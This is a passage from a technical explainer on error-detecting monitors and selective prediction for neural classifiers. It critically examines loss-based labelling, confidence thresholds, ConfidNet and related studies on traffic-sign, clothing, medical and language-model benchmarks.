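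The ranking error is the base model's accuracy on the share k of inputs where it is most likely to be right, minus its accuracy on the share k where its confidence is highest. Statistical noise shrinks with the square root of the number of test inputs, so halving it takes four times as much data.

The example of signs in the rain shows how the terms add up. If the system must accept 9,000 of the 10,000 images, which all have the same confidence, it picks at random and reaches an accuracy of about 99.5%. Picking the 9,000 clear-weather images would give 99.9%, so the ranking error is 0.4 percentage points. A perfect rule would reach 100%, and the remaining 0.1 points come from the 9 errors in clear weather, which are due to noise or to weaknesses of the base model.

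A monitor mainly targets the ranking error. It cannot make the base model more accurate, and it cannot resolve real ambiguity if it has only the same input. If a sign is too blurred to identify in a photograph, running more networks on that photograph will not help, although a second camera frame might. The size of the ranking error therefore limits how much a monitor can improve on the confidence threshold.

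The choice of base model mattered a great deal. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser reports a gap of 0.086 for the small network, 0.033 for the larger ResNet-18 and 0.031 for WideResNet-50. Replacing the small network with ResNet-18 reduced the gap far more than combining five small networks did, but switching from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-50 reduced it only slightly further.

Noise also widened the gap. Rabanser and Papernot generated two interlocking crescents of points and made them overlap more and more. They also tested networks on photographs that human annotators often disagreed about how to label. In both cases, accuracy on accepted predictions fell as the noise increased.

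A smaller test with language models gave similar results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the gap was 0.107 for Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 for the version with 12 billion. The smaller model's gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. The sorting relied on agreement between people and language models, so the noisiest quarter probably includes some questions that are difficult but not ambiguous. The gap also widened on corrupted images and on tissue scans from another hospital.

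The decomposition is more useful as a checklist than as an exact account of where errors come from, because it gives only an upper limit and its terms affect one another. For example, a larger base model often makes fewer errors and also ranks its predictions better. The decomposition also counts all errors equally, however much harm they do.

### Confidence is hard to beat

Confidence has many flaws, and the best-known test of whether more elaborate scores do better is FD-Shifts, a benchmark from *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022). It compares scores from four research fields that had rarely tested their methods against one another. The tests cover six image collections, with ordinary test images and altered conditions such as corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes and new classes.

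The table gives results for some of the methods, all on small convolutional networks. Each figure is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all possible thresholds, so lower is better. The dropout method runs the network 50 times with random units switched off and averages the probabilities. ConfidNet adds a component that learns to estimate the true-class probability. Deep Gamblers trains the classifier with an extra output for withholding a prediction.

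| Test images | Confidence | Confidence with dropout | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.0% | 6.7% | 7.3% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-100, unfamiliar subtypes | 23.0% | 21.7% | 23.2% | 37.6% |
| Tissue scans | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Tissue scans, another hospital | 14.3% | 15.1% | 13.2% | 21.8% |

ConfidNet halved the error rate on ordinary tissue scans but more than doubled it on wildlife photographs. Results on the tissue scans varied widely between training runs. Across the whole benchmark, no method consistently beat plain or dropout-averaged confidence, except on images of entirely new classes. On those, methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs did best when the images were very different from the training data, such as house numbers shown to an animal classifier. This advantage mostly disappeared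 when the new classes resembled the old ones.

Some earlier claims of progress depended on how researchers measured it. ConfidNet's developers reported that it separated errors from correct predictions on CIFAR-100 better than dropout did, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate and left fewer accepted errors overall.

Confidence can also perform badly simply because of rounding. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent values extremely close to 1. Once the highest raw score leads the others by about 17, the software rounds the confidence to exactly 1. This happened to about 82% of predictions from one accurate vision transformer tested on the ten-class collection CIFAR-10. No threshold can separate errors from correct predictions if both have a confidence of exactly 1. A randomly chosen correct prediction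 ranked above a randomly chosen error 85.9% of the time with 32-bit numbers and 94.9% of the time with 64-bit numbers. Developers should rule out this problem before they build a monitor.

Other benchmarks broadly agree. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that no advanced score consistently beat confidence across its medical datasets. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) applied a different overall measure to the FD-Shifts data and found that the ranking of methods changed substantially on most datasets, so the order of the leading methods is less certain than the general finding. The literature review in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still concludes that elaborate alternatives rarely outperform simple scores based on a single run of the network. It also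 reports that a benchmark of medical images under changed conditions found no single best score.

These comparisons mostly test each score as a replacement for confidence, over the full range of predictions. A monitor placed behind a threshold only has to find errors among predictions that are already confident. A score that does worse than confidence over all predictions could still help the monitor if it makes different mistakes.

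Ahmed and Abbas's plant classifier shows how little a threshold may achieve in that range. They chose thresholds using validation images and applied them to 16,363 test images. The table's counts of predictions and errors are calculated from their percentages.

| Intended coverage | Predictions accepted | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16,363 | 252 | 1.54% |
| 98% | 16,019 | 95 | 0.59% |
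| 95% | 15,515 | 51 | 0.33% |
| 90% | 14,710 | 47 | 0.32% |
| 80% | 13,045 | 42 | 0.32% |

The threshold works well at first. The 344 least confident predictions include 157 errors, so almost half of these rejections catch an error. The next 504 rejections catch another 44 errors. After that, lowering the coverage from 95% to 80% rejects 2,470 more predictions and catches only 9 errors, compared with about 8 for random rejection.

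A stricter threshold of 0.999 would have stopped every error in this test, because none has a confidence above that. But it would also have rejected more than a fifth of all images, since 42 of the errors are among the 80% of images with the highest confidence. Chow's threshold of 0.99 would also have rejected more than a fifth, and it would have missed the 18 errors with a confidence above 0.99. If an error is 100 times as bad as a rejection, those 18 errors are as bad as 1,800 rejections.

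## How does loss-based labelling train a monitor, and what did it catch?

A confident error produces a high loss, but a running system cannot compute the loss without the correct label. In loss-based labelling, a developer computes the loss beforehand on labelled images, then trains a second network to recognise the kinds of image on which the loss was high. Scholz and colleagues tested this method on traffic signs and pictures of clothing.

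### The procedure

1. Train the base model on part of the labelled data, then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on labelled images that it did not train on, and compute its loss on each one.
3. Choose a loss threshold t. Label an image "positive" if the loss exceeds t and "negative" if it does not. These labels replace the original ones, such as "limit 30".
4. Train a network with two outputs, the monitor, on the same images with the new labels.
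5. In operation, show each image to the monitor first. If it gives "positive" a probability above a decision boundary d, reject the image. Otherwise pass it to the base model.

The threshold t determines what the monitor learns, so changing it means relabelling the images and training again. A developer can change the boundary d at any time, because it only affects how readily the trained monitor rejects. Scholz and colleagues used d = 0.5 for their main results.

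The images in step 2 must be new to the base model because training lowers the loss on the images it uses. The base model may have memorised an image that it would otherwise misclassify, and its low loss on that image would hide the weakness. Setting images aside for the monitor leaves fewer to train the base model.

The developer needs the base model's class probabilities in step 2 but never its internal parameters, so the method works on a classifier bought from someone else. The developer can also change the monitor without changing the base model. Ferreira and colleagues point out that if rejection is built into the classifier instead, any change to the monitor requires retraining the whole model. They add that safety specialists can work on a separate monitor alongside the data scientists.

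### What the labels mean

Suppose the base model chooses among n classes. If its prediction is wrong, some other class has a probability at least as high as the correct class. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the true-class probability is at most 1/2. If the prediction is correct, the true-class probability is the largest of n numbers that add up to 1, so it is at least their average, 1/n. Taking minus the natural logarithm gives a bound on the loss in each case:

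wrong prediction: loss ≥ ln 2 ≈ 0.693

correct prediction: loss ≤ ln n

With two classes the bounds meet, so a threshold of 0.693 separates wrong predictions from correct ones, except for exact ties. With more classes the two ranges of losses overlap, because the upper bound for correct predictions rises to 2.30 for the 10 clothing classes and 3.76 for the 43 sign classes. The losses that Scholz and colleagues observed stay within these bounds. The lowest loss on a wrong prediction was 0.696 for clothing and 0.699 for signs, and the highest loss on a correct prediction was 1.353 for clothing and 1.757 for signs. A loss of 1.757 means that the base model identified a sign correctly with a confidence of only 0.17.

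A threshold on the loss is also a threshold on the true-class probability. An image is positive exactly when that probability is below e^(−t). The three thresholds in the experiments translate as follows:

| Loss threshold t | Positive if the true-class probability is below |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.549 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 |
| 0.005 | 0.995 |

Here are the labels for five invented predictions by a classifier with 43 sign classes:

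| Prediction | Confidence | True-class probability | Loss | t = 0.6 | t = 0.1 | t = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 | negative | negative | positive |
| Correct | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.16 | negative | positive | positive |
| Correct | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.92 | positive | positive | positive |
| Wrong | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.78 | positive | positive | positive |
| Wrong | 0.99 | 0.004 | 5.52 | positive | positive | positive |

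All three thresholds lie below 0.693, so each of them marks every error, however confident. They differ only in how many correct predictions they mark as well. For a correct prediction the true-class probability is the confidence, so the labels mark every correct prediction with a confidence below e^(−t). For any t below ln 2, the positives are therefore

all predictions with confidence below e^(−t), and all errors with confidence at or above e^(−t).

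A confidence threshold of e^(−t) rejects exactly the predictions in the first half of that line, so the system can find them from the base model's output without a monitor. The labels add only the confident errors in the second half, and the monitor has to learn both groups from the image alone.

### A threshold that would mark only errors

Raising t removes correct predictions from the positives. At t = ln n, an image is positive only if its true-class probability is below 1/n. A correct prediction always gives the true class at least 1/n, so every positive is an error. The label also covers every error with a confidence above 1 − 1/n, because the other classes, including the correct one, then share less than 1/n. That limit is 0.9 for ten classes and 0.977 for 43. In the table above, only the last prediction, the confident error, has a loss above ln 43 = 3.76.

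These labels give the monitor very few positives to train on. On the clothing test set, the base model made 194 errors with a confidence above 0.9 in 10,000 predictions, so a training set of 10,000 similar images might contain only a few hundred positives.

Rare positives are a problem even for a monitor that has learned all it can from its training images. By Bayes' rule, the odds it gives to "positive" are the ratio of positives to negatives in its training data, multiplied by how many times as common the image's features are among positives as among negatives. If 2% of the training images are positive, the features must be 49 times as common among positives for the probability to reach 0.5, so with d = 0.5 the monitor would hardly ever reject anything. If 31.5% are positive, as on the clothing test images at t = 0.1, the features need to be only 2.2 times as common.

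A lower d fixes that problem but does not help a monitor that has seen too few errors to learn what they have in common. Research on other error detectors provides examples of both problems. *Identifying Incorrect Classifications with Balanced Uncertainty* (Li, Zheng and Zhang, 2021) used the same clothing pictures. It started from a detector that estimates the true-class probability, as *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) proposed, and gave the most common values less weight in training. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions kept, rose from 65.2% to 81.1%. But the chance that the detector ranked a random error as more doubtful than a random correct prediction rose only from 88.0% to 88.4%, so the original detector had ranked the predictions about as well but had its cut-off in the wrong place.

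The outcome was worse on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) trained detectors to predict whether a classifier was right. One classifier was wrong on 16% of the validation images, and a detector trained with ordinary cross-entropy loss caught 0.02% of those errors. It ranked a random error as more doubtful than a random correct prediction only 51.6% of the time, so moving the cut-off would not have fixed this. A loss function that penalises missed errors more steeply raised these figures to 38% and 73.7%, but the detector then rejected 12.5% of correct predictions. Luo and colleagues trained their detectors on the classifier's own training images, where errors were probably much rarer than 16%. Training them on fresh images might have worked better.

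Scholz and colleagues ran into this problem at t = 0.6, where the monitor did not properly learn to separate the two classes. This is somewhat surprising, because all errors are labelled positive at this threshold and the clothing model got 12% of its test images wrong. They conclude that t must be low enough to produce enough positives, and they use 0.1 for clothing and 0.005 for signs in their main results. The extra positives are correct predictions with modest confidence, which a confidence threshold would have rejected anyway.

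### The two experiments

The signs come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) and the clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes, shoes and bags in ten categories.

| | Traffic signs | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 43 | 10 |
| Image size in pixels | 32 × 32, colour | 28 × 28, grey |
| Official training images | 39,209 | 60,000 |
| Of these, used to train the monitor | 7,840 (20%) | 10,000 (17%) |
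| Test images | 12,630 | 10,000 |
| Base model | LeNet-5, 85,000 parameters | One hidden layer of 128 units, 100,000 parameters |
| Monitor | LeNet-5, 85,000 parameters | Two hidden layers of 32 units, 26,000 parameters |
| Accuracy of the base model | 90.48% | 88.04% |

LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network from the 1990s. Scholz and colleagues kept the sign collection's uneven class sizes. They used a validation set to choose t and to decide when to stop training the monitor. They describe this set as 10% of the base model's training data. If the base model had learned from those images, its losses on them would be unusually low, and the set would be a poor guide to the best t.

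They compared each monitor with a confidence threshold that gives a similar remaining error rate. The last row of the table shows the remaining error rate divided by the share of inputs accepted. All figures are percentages.

| | Signs: base model alone | Signs: monitor, t = 0.005 | Signs: confidence ≥ 0.8 | Clothing: base model alone | Clothing: monitor, t = 0.1 | Clothing: confidence ≥ 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
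| Remaining error rate | 9.52 | 2.11 | 2.29 | 11.96 | 2.08 | 1.94 |
| Remaining accuracy rate | 90.48 | 53.21 | 82.87 | 88.04 | 60.83 | 68.98 |
| Errors caught | 0 | 77.87 | 75.95 | 0 | 82.61 | 83.77 |
| Inputs rejected | 0 | 44.69 | 14.81 | 0 | 37.09 | 29.04 |
| Selective risk | 9.52 | 3.81 | 2.69 | 11.96 | 3.31 | 2.74 |

The confidence threshold did better than the monitor on both collections. On signs, the monitor caught two percentage points more errors than the threshold but rejected three times as many inputs. It rejected five correct predictions for every error it caught, compared with about one for the threshold. On clothing, the ratios were 2.8 for the monitor and 1.9 for the threshold. The predictions the monitor let through were also less reliable, with a selective risk of 3.8% on signs and 3.3% on clothing, compared with 2.7% on both for the threshold. Scholz and colleagues acknowledge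 that the threshold rejects fewer correct predictions, but they argue for the monitor based on which errors it catches.

The monitor rejected 44.69% of the signs and caught 77.87% of the errors, about 1.7 times as many as rejecting the same share at random would catch. On clothing, it caught 2.2 times as many errors as random rejection would. The confidence threshold caught 5.1 times as many errors as random rejection would on signs and 2.9 times as many on clothing.

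According to the abstract, the error rate improves by up to an order of magnitude. In the table, the remaining error rate falls by a factor of 4.5 on signs and 5.8 on clothing, partly because the monitor accepts fewer inputs. Selective risk, which random rejection cannot lower, falls by factors of 2.5 and 3.6. With a lower d, the monitor would reject more inputs and reduce the remaining error rate further.

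### Why the sign monitor rejected so much

Scholz and colleagues suggest that the signs were harder because the images contain more numbers and there are 43 classes. A simpler explanation is how the labels are defined. At t = 0.005, the monitor learns to reject every correct prediction with a confidence below 0.995, while the threshold in the comparison rejects only those below 0.8. Even a monitor that reproduced its labels perfectly would have rejected many more correct predictions than the threshold did.

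The signs may have needed such a low t partly because of how the images were collected. A camera in a moving car filmed each sign as the car approached, and the Institut für Neuroinformatik, which publishes the collection, supplies the training images in tracks of 30 pictures of one physical sign. The 39,209 training images therefore show only about 1,300 different signs. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, who built the collection, kept all the images of one sign in the same subset because the subsets would not be independent otherwise (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012).

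Scholz and colleagues do not state whether they did the same when they set aside images for the monitor. If they picked 20% of the images at random, almost all of them showed a sign that the base model had seen in other frames. The base model would then have had a low loss on most of them, and only a very low t would have produced enough positives. The monitor would also have learned less about how the base model fails on unseen signs, which make up the test set. Splitting the images by track would be an easy way to check whether this affected the results.

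### What the clothing monitor rejected

For clothing, Scholz and colleagues also published the monitor's confusion matrix, which counts how often its answers matched the labels. Of the 10,000 test images, 3,153 were positive. The base model made only 1,196 errors, so the other 1,957 positives, or 62%, were correct predictions. Combining the matrix with the results table shows what happened to each type of prediction:

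| Base model's prediction | Label | Monitor accepted | Monitor rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | positive | 208 | 988 | 1,196 |
| Correct, confidence below 0.905 | positive | 274 | 1,683 | 1,957 |
| Correct, confidence 0.905 or more | negative | 5,809 | 1,038 | 6,847 |

The monitor was slightly better at finding correct predictions made with low confidence (86%) than errors (83%). Almost half of its 3,709 rejections were correct predictions labelled for rejection, and another 1,038 were correct predictions that it should have kept.

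Confident errors made up very little of what the monitor was learning to detect. At most 194 of the 3,153 positives in the test images, about 6%, were errors with a confidence of 0.905 or more. A confidence threshold could have identified the other 94%. The monitor's training images were probably similar. A network can match such labels fairly well by predicting where the base model has low confidence, even if it misses every confident error.

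The monitor's decisions also depended heavily on the type of garment. T-shirts, pullovers, coats and shirts, the four classes the base model recognised least well, accounted for 76% of its rejections. The monitor rejected 889 of the 1,000 coats, and the base model misclassified 29% of the coats that were accepted, compared with 26% without the monitor. The error rate fell for every other class, including a drop from 14% to 3% for T-shirts.

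A much cruder rule shows how far the garment type alone would go. The system could reject an image whenever the base model predicts one of those four classes:

| Rule | Inputs rejected | Errors caught | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the four weakest classes | 39.3% | 73.0% | 5.3% |
| Monitor, t = 0.1 | 37.1% | 82.6% | 3.3% |
| Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 29.0% | 83.8% | 2.7% |

The crude rule uses only the predicted class and needs no second network, yet it catches most of the errors that the monitor catches. The monitor still performs clearly better, so it must also have learned something about individual images.

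The monitor rejected every image in three classes of traffic sign, each of which makes up less than 1% of the collection. A car with this monitor would use its fallback at every such sign, so it would effectively be unable to read them. The monitor hardly reduced confusion between different speed limits. Scholz and colleagues reasonably take the rejection of poorly recognised classes as evidence that the monitor found the base model's weak points. However, a developer could find the same weak points with a table of accuracy by class and might then fix them by collecting more images of rare signs.

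### Did it catch errors at every level of confidence?

The method's main claimed advantage is that it catches errors at all levels of confidence. To test this, Scholz and colleagues plotted, for each confidence level, the share of all errors that were caught and had confidence at or below that level. A confidence threshold catches no errors above the threshold, so its curve goes flat there. The monitor's curve kept rising, so it caught some errors in every confidence range.

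The claim is true, but it would also be true of random rejection. A rule that discards 10% of all images at random catches about 10% of the errors at every level of confidence, and its curve never goes flat either. Among confident predictions, the monitor is useful only if it rejects a larger share of the errors than of the correct predictions. Scholz and colleagues also plotted the rejected correct predictions, and note that the monitor was less likely to reject the high-confidence ones. They give no numbers for the comparison, but the published totals provide half of it.

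On clothing, the monitor rejected 1,038 of the 6,847 correct predictions with a confidence of 0.905 or more, a false-alarm rate of 15.2%. To do better than rejecting predictions at random at the same rate, it had to catch more than 15.2% of the roughly 194 errors in that range, or about 30. The totals don't show whether it did, because the 208 errors it missed across all confidence levels could include all of the confident ones or none. The plot shows that it caught at least some of the confident errors, but the number could be almost anything up to all of them.

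On signs, the monitor has to catch a larger share of the confident errors to match random rejection. The base model made about 10,466 correct predictions with confidence above 0.8, and the monitor accepted only 6,720 correct predictions of any kind, so it rejected at least 3,746 of the confident ones, or 36%. The base model also made 289 errors with confidence above 0.8. The monitor missed about 266 errors altogether, so it must have caught at least 22 of the 289, or 8%. It would have needed to catch about 104 to match random rejection at that false-alarm rate.

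The most encouraging evidence comes from trousers, sandals, sneakers, bags and ankle boots, which the base model recognised at least 95% of the time. For these classes, the monitor caught 92 of 174 errors (53%) and rejected 447 of 4,826 correct predictions (9%). So even where the base model is usually right, the monitor rejected errors at nearly six times the rate of correct predictions. But some of those 92 errors were probably low-confidence, and a confidence threshold would have caught them too.

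### The experiment that would settle it

Scholz and colleagues tested the monitor against a confidence threshold but not behind one, which is the obvious place for it.

The clothing figures allow a rough estimate of the combined result. With a confidence threshold of 0.905 followed by the monitor, the system would accept 5,809 correct predictions instead of 6,847. The number of errors left depends on the unknown share of confident errors that the monitor catches:

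| Confident errors caught | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 165 | 2.8% |
| 50% | 97 | 1.6% |
| 80% | 39 | 0.7% |

At 15%, the monitor achieves nothing, because the threshold alone already gives a selective risk of about 2.8%. At 50%, it would remove 97 errors but also 1,038 correct predictions, or nearly 11 for each error. That could be worthwhile if acting on a wrong prediction is much worse than using the fallback. Even then, the monitor would have to be compared with a stricter confidence threshold that rejects the same number of inputs, since raising the threshold above 0.905 would also catch some of the 194 errors.

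A fair test would therefore compare the monitor with a stricter threshold, reporting confident-error recall and false-alarm rate for both over the same range of confidence. It would also train the monitor only on predictions that pass the first threshold, so that training no longer rewards it for detecting low confidence. All the positives would then be confident errors, but there would again be very few of them.

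Any such test needs repeated training runs. Scholz and colleagues report one set of figures per monitor and don't report the spread between runs, which can be large. Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, trained the same error detector three times with different random starting points. The detector ranked a random error as more doubtful than a random correct prediction 50.0%, 90.9% and 96.2% of the time, where 50% is no better than guessing. A single run could have made the method look useless or excellent. Arunan's detector reads a base model's internal activations and was unusually unstable, so a small monitor that sees only the image may vary much less.

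The results also depend on which images happened to be in the test sets. With about 1,200 errors in each set, the share caught has a standard error of just over one percentage point. The uncertainty is larger on signs, because the 12,630 test images show only about 421 physical signs. The monitor and the threshold differed in the share of errors they caught by 1.9 points on signs and 1.2 on clothing, which is too small to mean much. The shares of inputs they rejected differed by 30 and 8 points, which is far too large to be explained by the choice of images.

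The base models were also weak, even for 2022. Stallkamp and colleagues reported that convolutional networks had already classified these signs more accurately than human test subjects in a 2011 competition. Scholz and colleagues cite a version of LeNet with an error rate below 1% on signs and a network with an error rate of 3.09% on clothing. They argue that their small clothing network could never have come close to 3.09%, and say they left out the preprocessing behind the sign result to avoid introducing bias. Both choices are reasonable for what they call a proof of concept.

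The results may not carry over to a better base model. At an error rate of 1%, the sign test set would contain about 126 errors instead of 1,202, and only some of them would be confident. The developer would have to label far more images to collect the same number of positives. The remaining errors might also be harder to recognise. A small monitor can learn that coats and shirts are difficult for a small network, but a strong network may not have such a simple weakness.

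No replication of the experiments appears to have been published, and the lead author's later work on monitoring used a different approach. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, studied a network that estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages. They tested four detectors of out-of-distribution inputs but did not test loss-based labels. No detector handled every type of disturbance adequately. At the largest constant offset in the sensor signals, for example, the best detector flagged only about 65% of the inputs. The researchers recommend combining such detectors with checks elsewhere in the system.

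## What other labels and data can a monitor learn from?

In loss-based labelling, most positives are correct predictions with modest confidence, which a confidence threshold would reject anyway. A developer who wants the monitor to focus on errors, or only on confident errors, can train it on different labels. Any monitor also needs examples of the base model failing, and an accurate base model provides few.

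### Five targets for the same predictions

The previous section labelled five invented predictions by a classifier with 43 sign classes. The table shows five things a monitor could learn to predict about them, with 0.9 as the cut-off for a confident error.

| Prediction | Confidence | Wrong? | True-class probability | Loss | Loss above 0.1? | Confident error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.97 | no | 0.97 | 0.03 | no | no |
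| Correct | 0.85 | no | 0.85 | 0.16 | yes | no |
| Correct | 0.40 | no | 0.40 | 0.92 | yes | no |
| Wrong | 0.52 | yes | 0.46 | 0.78 | yes | no |
| Wrong | 0.99 | yes | 0.004 | 5.52 | yes | yes |

The simplest target is whether the prediction is wrong. This gives the same label to the fourth prediction, a near tie between two classes, and the fifth, an error made with near certainty. The last column marks only the fifth.

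True-class probability gives each prediction a graded score. The fifth prediction scores by far the lowest, but the fourth, which is wrong, scores higher (0.46) than the third, which is correct (0.40), so no cut-off perfectly separates the errors from the correct predictions.

Loss and true-class probability carry the same information, since each can be calculated from the other. Using a cut-off to turn either one into a yes/no label discards how far each prediction is from the cut-off. For example, losses of 0.16 and 5.52 both become "yes", although the prediction with a loss of 0.16 is correct.

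Monitors trained on the two numbers can still disagree. Training on a numerical target usually minimises the squared difference between the monitor's output and the target. If the monitor cannot tell a group of inputs apart, its best output for all of them is the group's average. Averaging probabilities and averaging losses can rank two groups in opposite orders, as in this invented case with 100 inputs per group:

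| Group | True-class probabilities | Average true-class probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 for 99 inputs, 0.001 for one | 0.980 | 0.079 |
| B | 0.95 for all 100 inputs | 0.950 | 0.051 |

A monitor trained on true-class probability rates group A as safer, even though it contains an error and group B contains none. A monitor trained on loss rates group B as safer, so loss is the better target for a designer who worries about rare confident errors. However, a few inputs can dominate training when the target is loss. The single error in group A adds about 47 to the total squared difference with loss as the target, but less than 1 with true-class probability. A mislabeled image can have the same effect.

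*Learning Loss for Active Learning* (2019) used loss as a numerical target, though not to reject predictions. In active learning, people label only the images that are likely to improve the model most. A small module connected to several layers of the model predicts the model's loss on each image, and the developer sends the images with the highest predicted loss to annotators. Making the module deeper or wider hardly changed its performance. *Learning to Rank for Active Learning* (2020) trains the module to rank images by loss. A monitor also needs only this ranking if its developer sets the cut-off separately.

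### ConfidNet

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) introduced ConfidNet and made true-class probability a training target. ConfidNet has five fully connected layers that take the features from the base model's second-to-last layer and output a number between 0 and 1.

The developer freezes the base model and trains the five layers to minimise the squared difference between their output and the true-class probability. In a second stage, the developer copies the base model's earlier layers and trains the copy together with ConfidNet. The base model itself stays frozen, so its predictions do not change.

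Under the paper's two guarantees, a prediction is correct if its true-class probability is above 1/2 and wrong if that probability is below 1/n. These are the bounds from the previous section, expressed as probabilities instead of losses. They apply to the actual true-class probability, so a ConfidNet estimate of 0.6 does not guarantee that the prediction is correct. A later version, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), adds the condition that the example must be properly labelled.

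The main results use average precision, which is the share of alarms that are right, averaged over cut-offs that catch anywhere from a few errors to all of them. Random alarms would score about the error rate. The table gives scores as percentages, and for at least some of the collections, the results are without the second training stage.

| Images | Confidence | ConfidNet, trained on the base model's own training images | ConfidNet, trained on held-out images |
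|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected network | 37.7 | 57.3 | 33.4 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 35.1 | 43.9 | 34.2 |
| House numbers | 48.2 | 50.7 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.4 | 49.9 | 48.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0 | 73.7 | 73.9 |
| Street scenes, classified pixel by pixel | 48.5 | 50.3 | 50.2 |

ConfidNet detected errors much better than the classifier's own confidence did on handwritten digits, but only two to five points better on other datasets. The FD-Shifts benchmark later found no consistent advantage for ConfidNet.

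The paper also trained the same network to predict only whether each prediction was correct. This lowered average precision from 49.9% to 48.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.5% to 49.0% on street scenes. The suggested explanation is that errors are scarce, so the network learns more from true-class probability, which also distinguishes between the many correct predictions. The differences are small but in the expected direction.

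### Marking only confident errors

Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, trained a detector using wrong answers with confidence above 0.7 as the positive class. The answers came from six language models responding to 920 yes-or-no health questions, each accompanied by documents from the web. The detector is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Its inputs are three measures of the language model's certainty and numerical summaries of the question and documents.

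In the hardest condition, the model received a single document that supported the wrong answer. Average accuracy fell to 42.5%, and confidence became useless as a warning because a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 47.8% of the time. The detector ranked such pairs correctly 71.8% of the time.

Han and colleagues then scored each answer by averaging confidence with the detector's output, so that a predicted error lowered the score. When the system answered only about a quarter of the questions, this score raised accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points over confidence alone. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, accuracy rose from 30% to 64%, so more than a third of the accepted answers were still wrong. Each test set had about 184 questions, so these accuracies were measured on only about 46 answers per model.

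It isn't clear how much the detector gained from labels that mark only confident errors. With two possible answers, confidence is never below 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 would mark practically every error. Han and colleagues tried cut-offs of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the detector helped at all three. With misleading documents, the lowest cut-off, 0.6, worked best. A detector trained on all errors might therefore have done about as well.

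The detector also had unusually many errors to learn from. More than half of the answers were wrong in the hardest condition, which gives about 420 errors among the 736 training questions. The detector had trained on questions with misleading documents, whereas a real system would not know in advance which documents are misleading.

Under these labels, a low-confidence error is a negative, so the monitor learns to accept it. This does no harm if a confidence threshold has already rejected such predictions, but otherwise the designer has to handle them.

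### How much do error labels add?

We can use a study of sleep recordings to separate the value of error labels from the value of extra information. *COVER* (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used a neural network that assigns each 30-second stretch of a brain recording to one of five sleep stages. The aim was to accept as many of the network's predictions as possible while keeping selective risk below 5%. The data consisted of 42,308 stretches from 20 people.

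The monitor is again a logistic regression, trained to predict whether the base model's prediction was wrong. It also uses a second classifier, a set of decision trees that works from 35 hand-designed measurements of the same recording. The monitor receives 14 numbers summarising each classifier's class probabilities and 9 measuring how far the two classifiers disagree. It can reject the base model's prediction but cannot replace it.

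The monitor's coverage was 48.8%, compared with 31.5% for confidence, with selective risk close to 4% for both. The last column of the table compares the methods when each accepts 20,639 predictions, with the same number from each person.

| Method | Error labels | Second classifier | Coverage | Errors among 20,639 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | no | no | 31.5% | 1,467 |
| Error score from the base model only | yes | no | 36.2% | 1,198 |
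| Combined probabilities of both classifiers | no | yes | 43.6% | 1,031 |
| Error score from both classifiers | yes | yes | 48.8% | 867 |

The second classifier added about 12 points of coverage and the error labels about 5, whether used separately or together. Most of the improvement therefore came from the second classifier, although learning from errors made both sources of information more useful. Disagreement between the classifiers was a poor signal on its own. A method that used only disagreement accepted 2,284 errors, because either classifier could be the wrong one.

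Song and colleagues also changed the monitor's training objective. Ordinary training aims for good judgements on every prediction, but predictions that the system clearly accepts or rejects do not need finer judgement. The refined version concentrates on predictions near the cut-off and maximises coverage at the chosen risk. Coverage rose to 50.4%. However, when the two versions were compared at equal numbers of accepted predictions, the refined monitor accepted 890 errors, slightly more than before, so the gain did not come from a better overall ranking.

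The refined monitor accepted very few of the base model's predictions of N1, the lightest sleep stage, including only 19 of the 831 correct ones. The study covers one group of 20 people, and Song and colleagues added the refinement after their planned analysis had missed its success criterion. The simpler comparison in the table is more convincing, though they also chose that version of the monitor after the planned analysis.

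### Held-out data and cross-fitting

The cleanest source of errors is labelled data that the base model has never trained on. In the first section's invented example, 10,000 such images contain 75 confident errors. To get those errors, a developer with 50,000 labelled images would have to withhold a fifth of them from the base model's training, which may well make the base model worse.

Training the monitor on the base model's own training images avoids that drawback, and ConfidNet did better this way in five of the six rows in the table above. On digits and house numbers, the version trained on held-out images did slightly worse than plain confidence. The held-out set was only a tenth of the data, and the digit classifiers were more than 97% accurate on both sets, so the held-out set contained fewer errors than the rest.

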